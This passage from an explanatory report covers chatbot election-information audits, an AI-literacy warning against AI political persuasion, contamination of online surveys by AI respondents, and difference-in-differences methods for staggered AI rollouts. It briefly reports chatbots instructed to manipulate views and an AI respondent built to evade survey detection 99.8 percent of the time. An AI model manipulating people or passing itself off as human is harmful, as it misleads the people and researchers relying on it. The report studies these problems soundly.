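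The real improvement in the States United audit was probably smaller than the measured one. The second round covered three states instead of six. Google had also begun replacing its written answers with bare lists of links, which made up at least 79 of the 402 responses and contained no statements that could be wrong. Many accurate answers were also incomplete. ChatGPT left out at least one candidate in 89 percent of its answers about who was running for governor.

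A larger audit in October 2026, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, found more errors. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that researchers entered popular Google searches, word for word, into seven AI products. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9 percent were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error message or no response 32 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

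NPR, the American public radio network, reported these results in November 2026, along with the companies' replies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the audit used its developer interface instead of the public website. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the two internally and found similar answers.

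The objection matters because voters normally use the website. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude shows people there who ask about registration or polling places a banner that links to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting guide. A comparison of the answers' wording could miss the banner's benefit. But a link to a good source doesn't correct a wrong deadline in the answer above it, and someone in a hurry may not click. Publishing the internal comparison would help settle the matter.

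ChatGPT's error rate of one in ten doesn't mean that it got worse after the States United audit, because the questions and places were different. An October 20 update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now drew on voting information compiled with state and local election officials, so the October figure may have been out of date by election day. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), another audit from that autumn, counted incomplete answers as failures too and found that 29 percent of answers to general questions in English failed.

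A survey question about trust in "AI chatbots" covers products that differ widely in accuracy. Researchers could instead ask about a named product and a particular subject, and audit the product on that subject in the same weeks. Repeating the audit with the same questions would show how much of any change in trust accuracy came from the product and how much from its users.

### Warnings about AI persuasion

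People can also become more cautious about an AI system without reporting less trust in AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy. In the other, Grok 4.5 argued about one of fifteen topics, such as whether the country needs more emphasis on traditional family ties. Before the conversation, randomly chosen participants read a short warning that people can instruct AI models to persuade or manipulate and that the models may present information selectively.

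The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 37 to 60 percent. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant further difference. Trust in generative AI in general fell by 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). The interval runs from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 0.7, so the data are consistent with a small loss of trust but not a large one.

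Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people against manipulation without making them distrust AI as a whole. That is plausible, but the experiments can't show that people became more discerning, because every chatbot in them was trying to persuade. They measured how far people follow an unreliable source, but not a reliable one. People who read the warning might have resisted a balanced and accurate chatbot just as much, which in signal detection terms would be a change in bias rather than sensitivity. To test this, researchers would need to give the same warning to people who then talk with a chatbot instructed to inform them accurately, and check whether they still learn from it.

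## Baselines recorded before AI and composite indices

Many records could serve as baselines for measuring the effects of AI, and some go back to the 1940s. But AI arrived in stages, alongside a pandemic and several elections, and few of the records are detailed enough to separate places that had an AI product from places that didn't.

### When AI began

"Before AI" has no single date. Facebook and YouTube used algorithms to choose what people saw long before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so a survey from 2021 offers a baseline for chatbots but not for recommendation algorithms. Google began showing AI Overviews by default in US searches in May 2024, which exposed people who had never decided to use AI. A baseline for AI Overviews recorded that April would come after ChatGPT had been available for 17 months.

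Exposure also grew slowly after each launch. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26 percent in December 2022 to 40 percent in August 2024 and 48 percent in February 2026. The series has a break in 2026, when Pew dropped a sentence explaining AI from the question.

The pandemic makes it hard to choose a normal year for comparison. In the Reuters Institute's international surveys, the average share of people who trusted most news most of the time was 38 percent in early 2020, 44 percent in early 2021 and 40 percent in early 2023. Trust therefore rose two points by 2023 if the baseline is 2020, but fell four points if the baseline is 2021. ChatGPT was only about two months old in early 2023, so it probably had little to do with either change.

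Later starting dates avoid the worst of the pandemic but fall close to other events. ChatGPT launched three weeks after the US midterm elections and five weeks after Elon Musk bought Twitter, which soon changed its staff, rules and verification system. AI Overviews reached all US users six months before a presidential election.

Gallup, an American polling company, has a longer series on trust in the mass media that shows how much the choice of baseline year matters. According to Gallup's *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low*, 32 percent of Americans had a great deal or fair amount of trust in both 2016 and 2023. But Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S* gives a figure of 45 percent for 2018. A comparison of 2023 with 2018 therefore shows a 13-point fall, while a comparison with 2016 shows no change. It is safer to use every available year before the launch and to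 report whether the conclusion holds with a different starting date.

### The main records

Among American academic surveys, the American National Election Studies have interviewed voters since 1948, and the General Social Survey has asked about social attitudes since 1972. The European Commission runs the Standard Eurobarometer survey in every EU country. Online activity also leaves records. The Wikimedia Foundation counts visits to Wikipedia pages, and archives such as Common Crawl and the Internet Archive keep copies of websites and forums.

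| Record | Start and frequency | Detail by place | What it measures | Main breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American National Election Studies | 1948; every presidential election | States, with few people in most | Feelings towards parties, policy views, some political knowledge | Web interviews added in 2012; no face-to-face interviews in 2020 |
| General Social Survey | 1972; every two years since 1994 | Nine regions in the public data | Confidence in the press, science and other institutions | 2020 round delayed to 2021 and moved mainly online |
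| Gallup media trust | 1972; most years since 1997 | Mainly national | Level of trust in the mass media | No readings between the 1970s and 1997 |
| Standard Eurobarometer | 1974; usually twice a year | Countries; small samples for regions | Trust in media and political institutions | Some countries moved online during the pandemic |
| Reuters Institute survey | 2012; yearly | Countries, about 2,000 people in each | News use and trust in news | Countries added over time |
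| Wikipedia page views | 2007; hourly | Countries, daily since 2015 | What people look up | New counting method in 2015; later changes to bot detection |
| Web and forum archives | 1996 for the oldest; varies by site | Rarely known | What people publish | Several platforms restricted access in 2023 |

Most of these records don't measure accuracy. The forecasting platforms and surveys of household inflation expectations do, though they cover fewer subjects.

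Changes in survey method can look like changes in society. People often give more agreeable answers to an interviewer in person than on a web form, so the General Social Survey's move online in 2021 could have lowered reported confidence in institutions without anyone losing confidence. Gallup's series on trust in the media has a gap between the 1970s, when 68 to 72 percent of Americans trusted the media, and 1997, when 53 percent did, so nobody can tell from it whether the fall was sudden or gradual.

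Measured trust also depends on how the question is worded. Gallup has a separate series on confidence in institutions, yearly since 1993, which counts people who have "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence. In that series, confidence in TV news and newspapers reached record lows in June 2026 (Bannister, 2026, *Public Confidence in TV News and Newspapers at Record Lows, Gallup Finds*). Three months later, Gallup's question about the mass media showed trust rising from 28 to 33 percent.

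That rise also shows how strongly politics can move these series. It came mainly from Republicans (Saad 2026, *U.S. Media Trust*), whose trust rose from 8 to 22 percent in a year, while trust among Democrats hardly changed (Fischer 2026, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*). A much smaller effect of AI would be hard to detect among swings of that size.

### Matching a record to a rollout

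When an AI product reaches some regions months before others, researchers can compare how a measure changes in each. They need data for each region and month, which most surveys lack. Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low* reports that Gallup interviewed 1,000 adults in two weeks of September 2025. That averages 20 people per state, which gives a state's percentage a margin of error of about 22 points.

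Combining states into two large groups helps less than one might expect. Suppose a researcher interviews n people in each of four samples, before and after the launch, in places with and without the product. If about half of the people in each sample give a certain answer, each percentage has a variance of 0.25/n. The four variances add up to 1/n, so the margin of error for the difference between the two changes is

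margin of error = 1.96 / √n

With 500 people in each sample, the margin of error is almost 9 points. Reducing it to 2 points would require about 9,600 people in each sample, or 38,400 interviews in total. Clustering and weighting would raise that number.

The Cooperative Election Study comes closer than the other American surveys. It has run every year since 2006, interviews about 60,000 people in election years and records where they live. But it takes place in the autumn, so it can't show what happened in the months after a May launch. Eurobarometer can compare countries before and after an AI product becomes available in some of them, if the launches are at least several months apart.

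Only the online records are detailed enough to follow a rollout from week to week. Wikimedia publishes daily views by country and article, leaving out rarely read articles and adding a little random noise to protect readers' privacy. Forum posts have exact times, but researchers usually have to guess a writer's location from the language of the post or the writer's membership of a local group.

Researchers can also apply a new measure to archived text, whereas they can't add a question to a survey that has already been run. For example, if they decide in 2026 to measure how often writers cite a source, they can compare posts from 2019 and 2026. They need to check that the archive covers the same kinds of sites and people in both years, because popular posts are more likely to survive and some publishers now block the programs that collect pages.

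### How much AI is in surveys?

A survey can stop measuring people if AI answers some of the questions. In an experiment reported in 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, an AI respondent built by the political scientist Sean Westwood evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time. The experiment doesn't show how often AI answers real surveys.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that much of the debate fails to distinguish between a person who asks a chatbot for help with an answer, a program that completes a whole survey, and a program that stays in a well-run panel, which would require it to keep up a believable identity for months. One of the researchers works for Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, and another has advised it.

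The best evidence on online research participants who get help from AI is *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). It compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 surveys and other tasks they had completed. The workers used ChatGPT on only 1 percent of the tasks, although 68 percent of them had used it on at least one. Twenty-one people accounted for 64 percent of the AI-assisted tasks. The rate of use did not detectably increase between December 2022 and February 2026.

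This estimate is probably higher than the rate among all Prolific workers, because everyone in the study used ChatGPT at least weekly. But the researchers didn't see help from other chatbots, which lowers the estimate. Use also varies by task, which the average doesn't show. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), 45 percent of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have had innocent reasons. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) puts reported use of language models at nearly one third in text-heavy paid online tasks.

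Estimates of how many survey responses come from programs acting on their own depend on the platform and the test. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) studied 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected programs in 11 to 16 percent of responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and in at most 1 percent from any other platform. Most of the detected programs resembled old-fashioned bots more than AI. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector, and Westwood objected that outsiders can't test the detector.

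Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave five detection tests to people from seven platforms and to 211 people they watched take the survey in person. Only 2.4 percent of the people they watched failed any of the tests. On the platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on Mechanical Turk, with the other five between 9 and 20 percent. People who look up answers or paste in text can also fail, so these rates don't estimate how many respondents were AI. The suspicious responses did affect the results of a question about how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Mechanical Turk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 among the people tested in person. Without the suspicious responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the difference was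 no longer statistically significant.

Low rates of automated responses on the better survey platforms may not last. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* that free AI models have made automated survey-taking much cheaper.

For now, ordinary fraud may be a larger problem than AI-written answers in opt-in polls, which anyone can sign up for. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center opt-in poll that asked 11,114 Americans whether they had done four things that almost nobody has done. Eighteen percent claimed at least one of them, and 10 percent said they had visited the International Space Station. Only about 1 percent gave an answer that looked AI-written when asked an open question. However, the poll dates from November 2024, and Pew added the AI category too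 late to check it against answers classified by people.

### What contamination does to a comparison

A small, constant amount of contamination would add an error to a survey but wouldn't create a trend. However, contamination may rise with the use of AI. Suppose 40 percent of people in each of two regions know a fact, and only one region has a new chatbot. If 10 percent of respondents there let the chatbot answer and it is always right, the survey will show 46 percent knowing the fact (0.9 × 40 + 10), a false gain of six points. At the 1 percent rate that Sehgal and colleagues found, the false gain would be only 0.6 points.

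Surveys that choose people at random are better protected against cheating. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling explains that members of its panel can't sign themselves up, have one account each and take fewer than two surveys a month for an average of $11, so cheaters would earn little. Opt-in polls are also especially unreliable on young adults and on rare beliefs such as conspiracy theories, both of which are important in research on AI. One weakness of random selection is that few people agree to take part. The cumulative response rate in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) was 3 percent.

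The General Social Survey, Gallup and Eurobarometer mainly recruit people at random but interview too few in each region. The Cooperative Election Study and the Reuters Institute's survey have larger samples or cover many countries, but both rely on opt-in panels from YouGov, which wasn't among the seven platforms that Zhang and colleagues tested.

Removing suspicious respondents can create a new break in a series. In the poll that Mercer analysed, 7 percent of people answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, a common sign of careless or dishonest answers. Excluding those who failed the trap questions reduced that share to 1 percent. Keeping only people the researchers could find in voter records raised it to 12 percent, because many honest respondents had declined to give their names. If a survey introduces such a filter in 2026, researchers should publish that year's results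 both with and without the filter, and apply the filter to earlier years where possible.

Online records have similar problems. In 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation noticed unusually heavy traffic that appeared to come from people, mostly in Brazil. After improving its detection, it concluded that much of the traffic in May and June had come from bots designed to look human, and that human page views had fallen about 8 percent from the same months of 2024. Anyone using the original counts would have missed most or all of the fall.

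Forum archives from after 2022 include an unknown share of machine-written posts. If posts become more polite or more alike, the writers may have changed, or chatbots may have written more of the text. Researchers have used AI-text detectors on Reddit, but these give only a rough estimate of the share. Older posts are almost free of this problem, so they make a good baseline, but the same difference makes them harder to compare with newer posts.

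### Labarre's epistemic vulnerability index

Since each record covers only part of epistemic health, it is tempting to combine several into one number. Labarre's epistemic vulnerability index does this for 20 Western democracies, using surveys from before ChatGPT. It has three components:

- how often people think they come across false news
- how much they distrust professional news media
- what share of them lack confidence that they can tell true news from false

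For the 19 European countries, the answers come from a Eurobarometer survey of February 2018. For the United States, Labarre used Pew surveys from 2019 and 2021. The components have different units, so Labarre converts each into a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a country is from the average of all 20:

z = (country's value − average of all countries) / standard deviation across countries

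The index is the sum of the three z-scores, and a higher score means a country is more vulnerable. For example, a country one standard deviation above average on exposure to false news, half a standard deviation above on distrust and average on confidence would score 1.5. Actual scores run from −5.19 in Finland to 3.92 in Hungary. The United States scores 2.47, the fourth highest.

The components fit together fairly well, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how consistently the parts of an index vary together) of 0.81. For three standardized components, this implies an average correlation of about 0.59. But countries with high distrust could tend to have low confidence even if the two don't change together within a country over time.

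A larger problem is that all three components measure people's own impressions rather than their accuracy. People who believe every hoax they read would report little exposure to false news and great confidence in spotting it, which would make their country look resilient. Some of the distrust that raised Hungary's score may also have been justified, since allies of the government owned much of the country's press in 2018.

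The American score is less comparable than the others because it uses different questions, and the trust question was asked after the start of the pandemic and the 2020 election. A statistical model with seven features, including the number of parties, the strength of populists and the audience of public television, accounted for about 77 percent of the variation in the index, after adjustment for the number of features. That figure is uncertain because the model covers only 20 countries. But most of these features change slowly, which suggests that the index may be better at describing lasting differences between countries than at detecting the effects of a new product.

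### Changes that an index can hide

When an index adds its components, opposite changes cancel out. If distrust rises by one standard deviation and the share of people who lack confidence falls by one, the epistemic vulnerability index stays the same, even though more people now doubt the news and more trust their own judgment. An index that combined forecast accuracy with source diversity would have the same weakness, since AI could plausibly improve one and reduce the other.

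Whether a composite index rises or falls can depend on how its components are weighted. If accuracy improves by 1 standard deviation and diversity worsens by 0.8, an index that adds the two with equal weights rises by 0.2. If diversity gets one and a half times the weight, the index falls by 0.2. The right weights can't be determined from the data, because they depend on how much accuracy a society would give up for diversity. Publishing the components alongside the index at least lets readers see what changed.

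Z-scores cause a further problem if researchers recalculate them for each new round of surveys. The average z-score across countries is then always zero, so a decline that affects every country equally does not show up in the scores. The table shows invented figures for three countries where distrust of the media rises by 20 points.

| Country | Distrust before | Distrust after | z-score before | z-score after, recalculated | z-score after, on the earlier scale |
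|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 50% | 70% | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The recalculated scores are the same as the old ones, even though country A now has as much distrust as country C had before. A country's score can also change when its level of distrust has not. If distrust had stayed at 40 percent in country B but fallen to 20 percent in A and 30 percent in C, country B's recalculated score would have risen from 0 to 1.

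This is a serious flaw when measuring the effects of AI, because a chatbot that reaches most countries at once could affect them all in the same way. Using the first round's average and standard deviation for every later round, as in the last column, fixes it. A repeat of Labarre's surveys, with the same questions in every country, could then show a common decline. It could show that AI caused the decline only if some countries had adopted AI later or less than others.

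## How staggered rollouts can identify a causal effect

When an AI product reaches some countries before others, researchers can use the countries still waiting for it to estimate what would have happened in the first group without it. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unexposed group from the change in an exposed group over the same period. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as arguably the most popular way to estimate causal effects without a randomized experiment.

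### An example with two countries

Suppose researchers test how well people in two countries tell reliable news from unreliable news, before and after an AI search tool launches in one of them.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch country | 40 | 37 | −3 |
| Comparison country | 30 | 33 | +3 |

Comparing the launch country's scores before and after the launch gives an effect of −3 but ignores whatever raised scores in the neighboring country. Comparing the two countries after the launch gives +4 but ignores the launch country's earlier 10-point lead. Difference-in-differences subtracts the neighbor's change from the launch country's change, which gives −3 − 3 = −6.

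This relies on parallel trends, the assumption that both countries would have changed alike without the tool. The launch country's counterfactual score is then 40 + 3 = 43, and the effect is 37 − 43 = −6. In general,

effect = (after − before in the launch country) − (after − before in the comparison country)

The researcher subtracts each country's earlier score from its later one, which removes the effect of lasting differences between the countries, such as better schools. Subtracting one country's change from the other's then removes the effect of events that move both scores equally.

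### What the method assumes

Parallel trends can fail because companies choose where to launch. If a company starts in the countries where people are giving up newspapers fastest, scores there may have been falling anyway. Parallel trends can also fail because something else changes around the time of the launch. Google changed its main search algorithm in August 2024, three months after it introduced AI Overviews, and Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that publishers' traffic fell after the two changes. If such an update affected some countries more than others, researchers could mistake its effect for that of AI Overviews.

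Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale. If trust rises from 20 to 30 percent in one country and from 40 to 50 percent in another, both gain ten points, but the first grows by half and the second by a quarter. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) therefore advises researchers to justify the assumption of parallel trends for the scale they use. If the order of a rollout is random, they can rely on that randomness instead. A company could randomize the order by drawing lots to decide which regions get a product first.

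Staggered rollout studies also assume that nobody reacts to the product before it arrives. Zhao and Berman report that about 75 percent of top news publishers told AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) not to visit their sites, starting in mid-2023. They were mostly responding to existing chatbots, but a publisher that expected AI answers in search results would have had the same reason to act early. Suppose an index of source diversity falls from 100 to 95 when a company announces a product and to 90 after the launch. A study that uses the day before the launch as its baseline will find a loss of 5 instead of 10. The remedy in *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026) is to move the start of the exposure back, in this case to the announcement.

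The comparison group must also be free of spillovers, the effects of one place's exposure on another. This is hard to guarantee for AI products because information crosses borders. Zhao and Berman found that after ChatGPT's launch, interactive elements on news publishers' pages increased by 68 percent relative to retail websites. If publishers made similar changes in response to AI Overviews, people in France would see the changed pages too, even though Google doesn't show AI Overviews there. Suppose a tool lowers scores by 6 points where it launches and by 2 points in the comparison country. Difference-in-differences would show a loss of only 4 points, and it would show no loss if the tool harmed both countries equally.

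### Effects by launch date

Most rollouts have several launch dates, and the effect may differ between early and late adopters or grow with time. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) therefore defines a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period. The average treatment effect on the treated, ATT(g, t), is the average effect in period t on the places that first got the product in period g. For example, ATT(2024, 2026) is the average effect in 2026 on countries where the product launched in 2024.

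To estimate it, researchers go back to the last period before the group's launch, g − 1:

ATT(g, t) = (Yₜ − Y in period g − 1, for group g) − (Yₜ − Y in period g − 1, for the comparison group)

Here Y is the average outcome. The formula follows from applying the parallel trends assumption one year at a time. Without the product, the 2024 group's average outcome would have changed by as much as the comparison group's did between 2023 and 2024, and likewise in each later year through 2026. Adding those changes to the group's 2023 average gives its expected outcome in 2026 without the product.

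The comparison group can include places that never get the product, places that haven't got it yet, or both. Using both provides more data but usually requires a stronger assumption. *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025) contrasts two versions of the parallel trends assumption, one that applies only after a launch and uses places that never get the product as the comparison, and one that applies to all groups in all periods.

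Callaway and Sant'Anna's method also lets researchers give more weight to comparison places that resemble the adopters, for instance in income or age. Their formula assumes that a product stays once it arrives, so it doesn't directly fit a ban that a government later lifts. *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) discusses exposures that switch on and off.

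### When an early adopter serves as the comparison

Before these methods became common, most researchers analysed staggered rollouts with a two-way fixed-effects regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the outcome in country i and period t, αᵢ is the country's usual level, λₜ is the change common to all countries in that period, and εᵢₜ is the remaining error. Dᵢₜ is 1 once the country has the product and 0 before, so β is meant to be the product's effect. With two countries and two periods, β equals the difference-in-differences estimate, but with staggered launches it can be a badly wrong estimate of the effect.

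In the following example, every country would gain 1 point per period without the product. The product adds 1 point in country A's first period with it and 3 points in the second. It adds 1 point in country B, which gets it in period 3.

| Country | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (launch in period 2) | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| B (launch in period 3) | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| C (no launch) | 30 | 31 | 32 |

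A researcher might estimate the effect in B by comparing its change between periods 2 and 3 with the change in A, since A had the product throughout. B gained 2 points and A gained 3, so the estimate is −1 even though every effect is positive. The estimate is wrong because the effect in A was still growing. Both groups share a gain of 1 point, which cancels out. This leaves B's effect of 1 point minus the 2 points by which A's effect grew, which is −1.

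If the data cover only A and B, the regression weights this comparison equally with the sound one between periods 1 and 2, when A gained 2 points and B gained 1. The average of −1 and 1 is zero, so the regression would estimate that the product had no effect. If the effect in A had grown to 4 points instead of 3, β would be −0.5.

The same result is a weighted sum of the three true effects, with weights of 1 for A's first period, −0.5 for A's second and 0.5 for B's first, so the sum is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) shows that negative weights are most likely for early adopters and late periods, as with A's second period. In an analysis of overdose deaths, *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026) explains that a regression can also find a positive effect when every true effect is negative.

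Including country C in the regression raises the weight on A's second period from negative to zero. β is still too low: it equals 1, while the average of the three true effects is 1.67. Leaving out the largest effect entirely is a serious flaw in a study of slow effects such as the loss of skills.

Researchers can fix this by comparing each adopter only with places that don't yet have the product. Between periods 2 and 3, B gained 2 points and C gained 1, so the effect in B is 1 point. Between periods 1 and 3, A gained 5 points and C gained 2, so the effect in A's second period with the product is 3 points. Researchers can then average the effects by time since launch, which gives 1 point for the first period and 3 for the second. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), a survey of the subject, describes free software that does this.

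Economists often call comparisons with earlier adopters "forbidden", but they disagree somewhat about how serious the problem is. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) argues that negative weights don't necessarily disqualify a method, since parallel trends is only an approximation. *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) argues that the regression is probably unbiased, and considerably more precise than the alternatives, if effects develop in the same way in early and late adopters and the regression has a separate coefficient for each period since launch. With these coefficients, the regression recovers the correct effects of 1 and 3 from A and B alone, because it assumes that both countries have the same first-period effect. If B's first-period effect had been 2, the regression would have put A's second-period effect at 2 instead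 of 3.

Without C, a researcher who wanted to avoid this assumption could not estimate any effect in period 3, because every country would have the product. AI Overviews are already available in nearly every country, and few researchers would expect trends in, say, Germany to match the average of the countries without them, such as France, Iran and Cuba.

Callaway and Sant'Anna tested their method by studying how minimum wages affected teenage employment in American states from 2001 to 2007. They found that higher minimum wages tended to reduce employment, whereas a two-way fixed-effects regression that allowed for regional trends showed no reduction. But they advise caution about their result because the data from before the increases contradicted the assumption of parallel trends.

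### Access and use

A rollout gives people access to a product, which many of them will ignore. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of access on everyone who gets it, including those who never use it. If access affects only the people who start using the product,

intention-to-treat effect = share who start using it × average effect on them

If a chatbot raises each user's quiz score by 5 points and 5 percent of people use it in the first months, the average score across the population rises by 0.25 points. If 40 percent use it two years later, the average gain is 2 points, although the chatbot helps each user no more than before. Growing use is therefore another reason to expect the effect to grow over time, which biases the ordinary regression.

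Researchers can estimate the effect on new users by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the share of new users. This is valid only if access changes nothing for anyone else. If existing users also start to use the chatbot more, or users pass on what they learn to their friends, the estimate includes those changes too and exaggerates the effect on new users. For a question about a whole society, the intention-to-treat effect is often more useful because it includes the people who ignored the product.

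### Few countries, many respondents

Interviewing more people doesn't solve the problem of having few countries. Suppose each country's average moves up or down by chance from one survey to the next, because of scandals, elections and the like. Call the variance of these movements τ², and the variance of individual answers σ². With one launch country, one comparison country and n people in each of the four surveys,

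variance of the estimate = 4 × (τ² + σ²/n)

Only the second term shrinks as n grows, so if τ is 1 point, the margin of error is almost 4 points even with a million respondents per survey. With 20 comparison countries, it is still about 2.8 points, because the launch country's own movements remain. With ten launch countries and ten comparison countries, it falls to about 1.2 points, provided the movements are independent.

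People in the same place share the same shocks, so researchers who treat every respondent as a separate test of the launch can report far too much certainty. The standard correction is to cluster standard errors by place, but this is unreliable with only a handful of places. An alternative is to repeat the calculation for each comparison country as if it were the launch country. If the real launch country has the largest effect out of 20 countries, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With ten countries, it can't go below 0.1, however large the effect.

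### Checking for different trends

Researchers can check whether trends were parallel before a launch, but not whether they would have stayed parallel without it. An event-study plot shows the gap between adopters and the comparison group in each period, usually relative to the gap in the last period before the launch. If the points before the launch lie near zero and those after it don't, the result is more credible.

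Event-study plots are easy to misread. Suppose a product has no effect, but adopters gain 1 point a year on the comparison group both before and after its launch. A traditional plot shows a straight line through the launch (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2), so readers can see that the trend began earlier. *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods* (2024) warns that some newer methods calculate the points before the launch differently from those after it. If the earlier points show the change from one year to the next, and the later ones show the total change since the launch, the same data produce 1, 1, 1 before the launch and 1, 2, 3 after it. This creates a bend at the launch that readers could mistake for an effect of the product.

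Another check is to use a placebo date. The researcher drops all data from after the launch, pretends that the product arrived a year or two earlier, and repeats the analysis. If the design is sound, the analysis should show no effect. If it shows one, either the trends already differed or people were reacting in advance.

When no single country makes a good comparison, researchers can build a synthetic control, a weighted average of several countries that matches the launch country's past scores. Suppose the launch country scored 50, 54 and 52 in the three years before the launch. One unexposed country scored 40, 50 and 42, and another scored 60, 58 and 62. Their average matches the launch country's score in all three years. If they score 46 and 60 after the launch, the synthetic control scores 53. If the launch country then scores 50, the estimated effect is −3. However, with only three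 years to match and enough countries to choose from, some combination will match by luck.

Researchers can ask how far from parallel the trends would have to be to overturn the result, rather than whether they were parallel. Honest DiD, a method that the tutorial *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* credits to Rambachan and Roth (2023), does this by calculating bounds on the effect. Suppose that before the launch, the gap between two groups never changed by more than 0.5 points a year, and that the estimated effect in the first year afterward is 2 points. If the later trends diverge by no more than the earlier ones did, the true effect is between 1.5 and 2.5 points. The effect could be zero only if the later trends diverged by four times the earlier maximum. *From Pre-Trends to Bounds* (2022) uses a similar idea.

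The bounds widen with time because the divergence can accumulate, so the method is least informative about slow effects. In the second year, the same assumption allows an error of 1 point, so an estimate of 2 points would mean a true effect between 1 and 3 points. Sampling error would widen both ranges.

### Broadband and hostility between parties

Researchers have linked rollouts of earlier media to large surveys of what people think. Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar (2017), in *The Hostile Audience*, studied whether broadband internet made Americans more hostile to the other party. They used an instrumental variable rather than difference-in-differences. An instrumental variable here is something that changes people's access to a technology but should have no other influence on the outcome.

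Their instrument was a set of state laws, all passed before 2002, on when and how companies could lay cables across public land. Strict laws made it more expensive to build a network, so counties in those states had fewer broadband providers. The researchers combined these data with surveys of 114,803 people who leaned towards a party, taken during the 2004 and 2008 presidential campaigns. They measured hostility by how much better people rated their own party's presidential candidate than the other party's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

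If every state had adopted the least restrictive laws, hostility would have risen from 0.65 to about 0.67. On the original 0-to-10 scale, the gap between the two candidates' ratings would have grown from about 3 points to 3.4. Hostility differed by about 0.07 between counties with the fewest and the most providers, or by 0.04 when the researchers added instruments based on terrain, which also affects the cost of laying cables.

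The design is valid only if the laws have no other connection to partisan feeling. Lelkes and colleagues found no significant relationship between the laws and a state's ideology, income, education or level of hostility in 2000. But because the laws varied only between states, the effective sample was 48 states, however many people responded, and these tests could easily miss a moderate difference.

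Trussler (2020) used a design closer to a staggered rollout, following American congressional districts over four election cycles as broadband gradually spread. Faster internet made people less likely to vote for different parties in different races. The two studies used different outcomes and sources of variation, so a flaw in either design is less likely to explain both results.

### 3G and confidence in government

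Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, studied the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks that let people browse the web freely and watch videos on their phones. They matched coverage maps to Gallup World Poll interviews with 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. The poll interviewed only about 65 people per region in a typical year, too few to say much about any one region, but the study covered 13,004 combinations of region and year.

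The main analysis was a difference-in-differences regression with region and year fixed effects. Going from no coverage to full coverage reduced the share of people with confidence in their national government by 6.3 percentage points. Coverage grew by 39 points in the average region, which implies a fall of about 2.5 points (0.39 × 6.3) from an average of 51 percent. The share who thought government corruption was widespread rose by 1.4 points from 77 percent.

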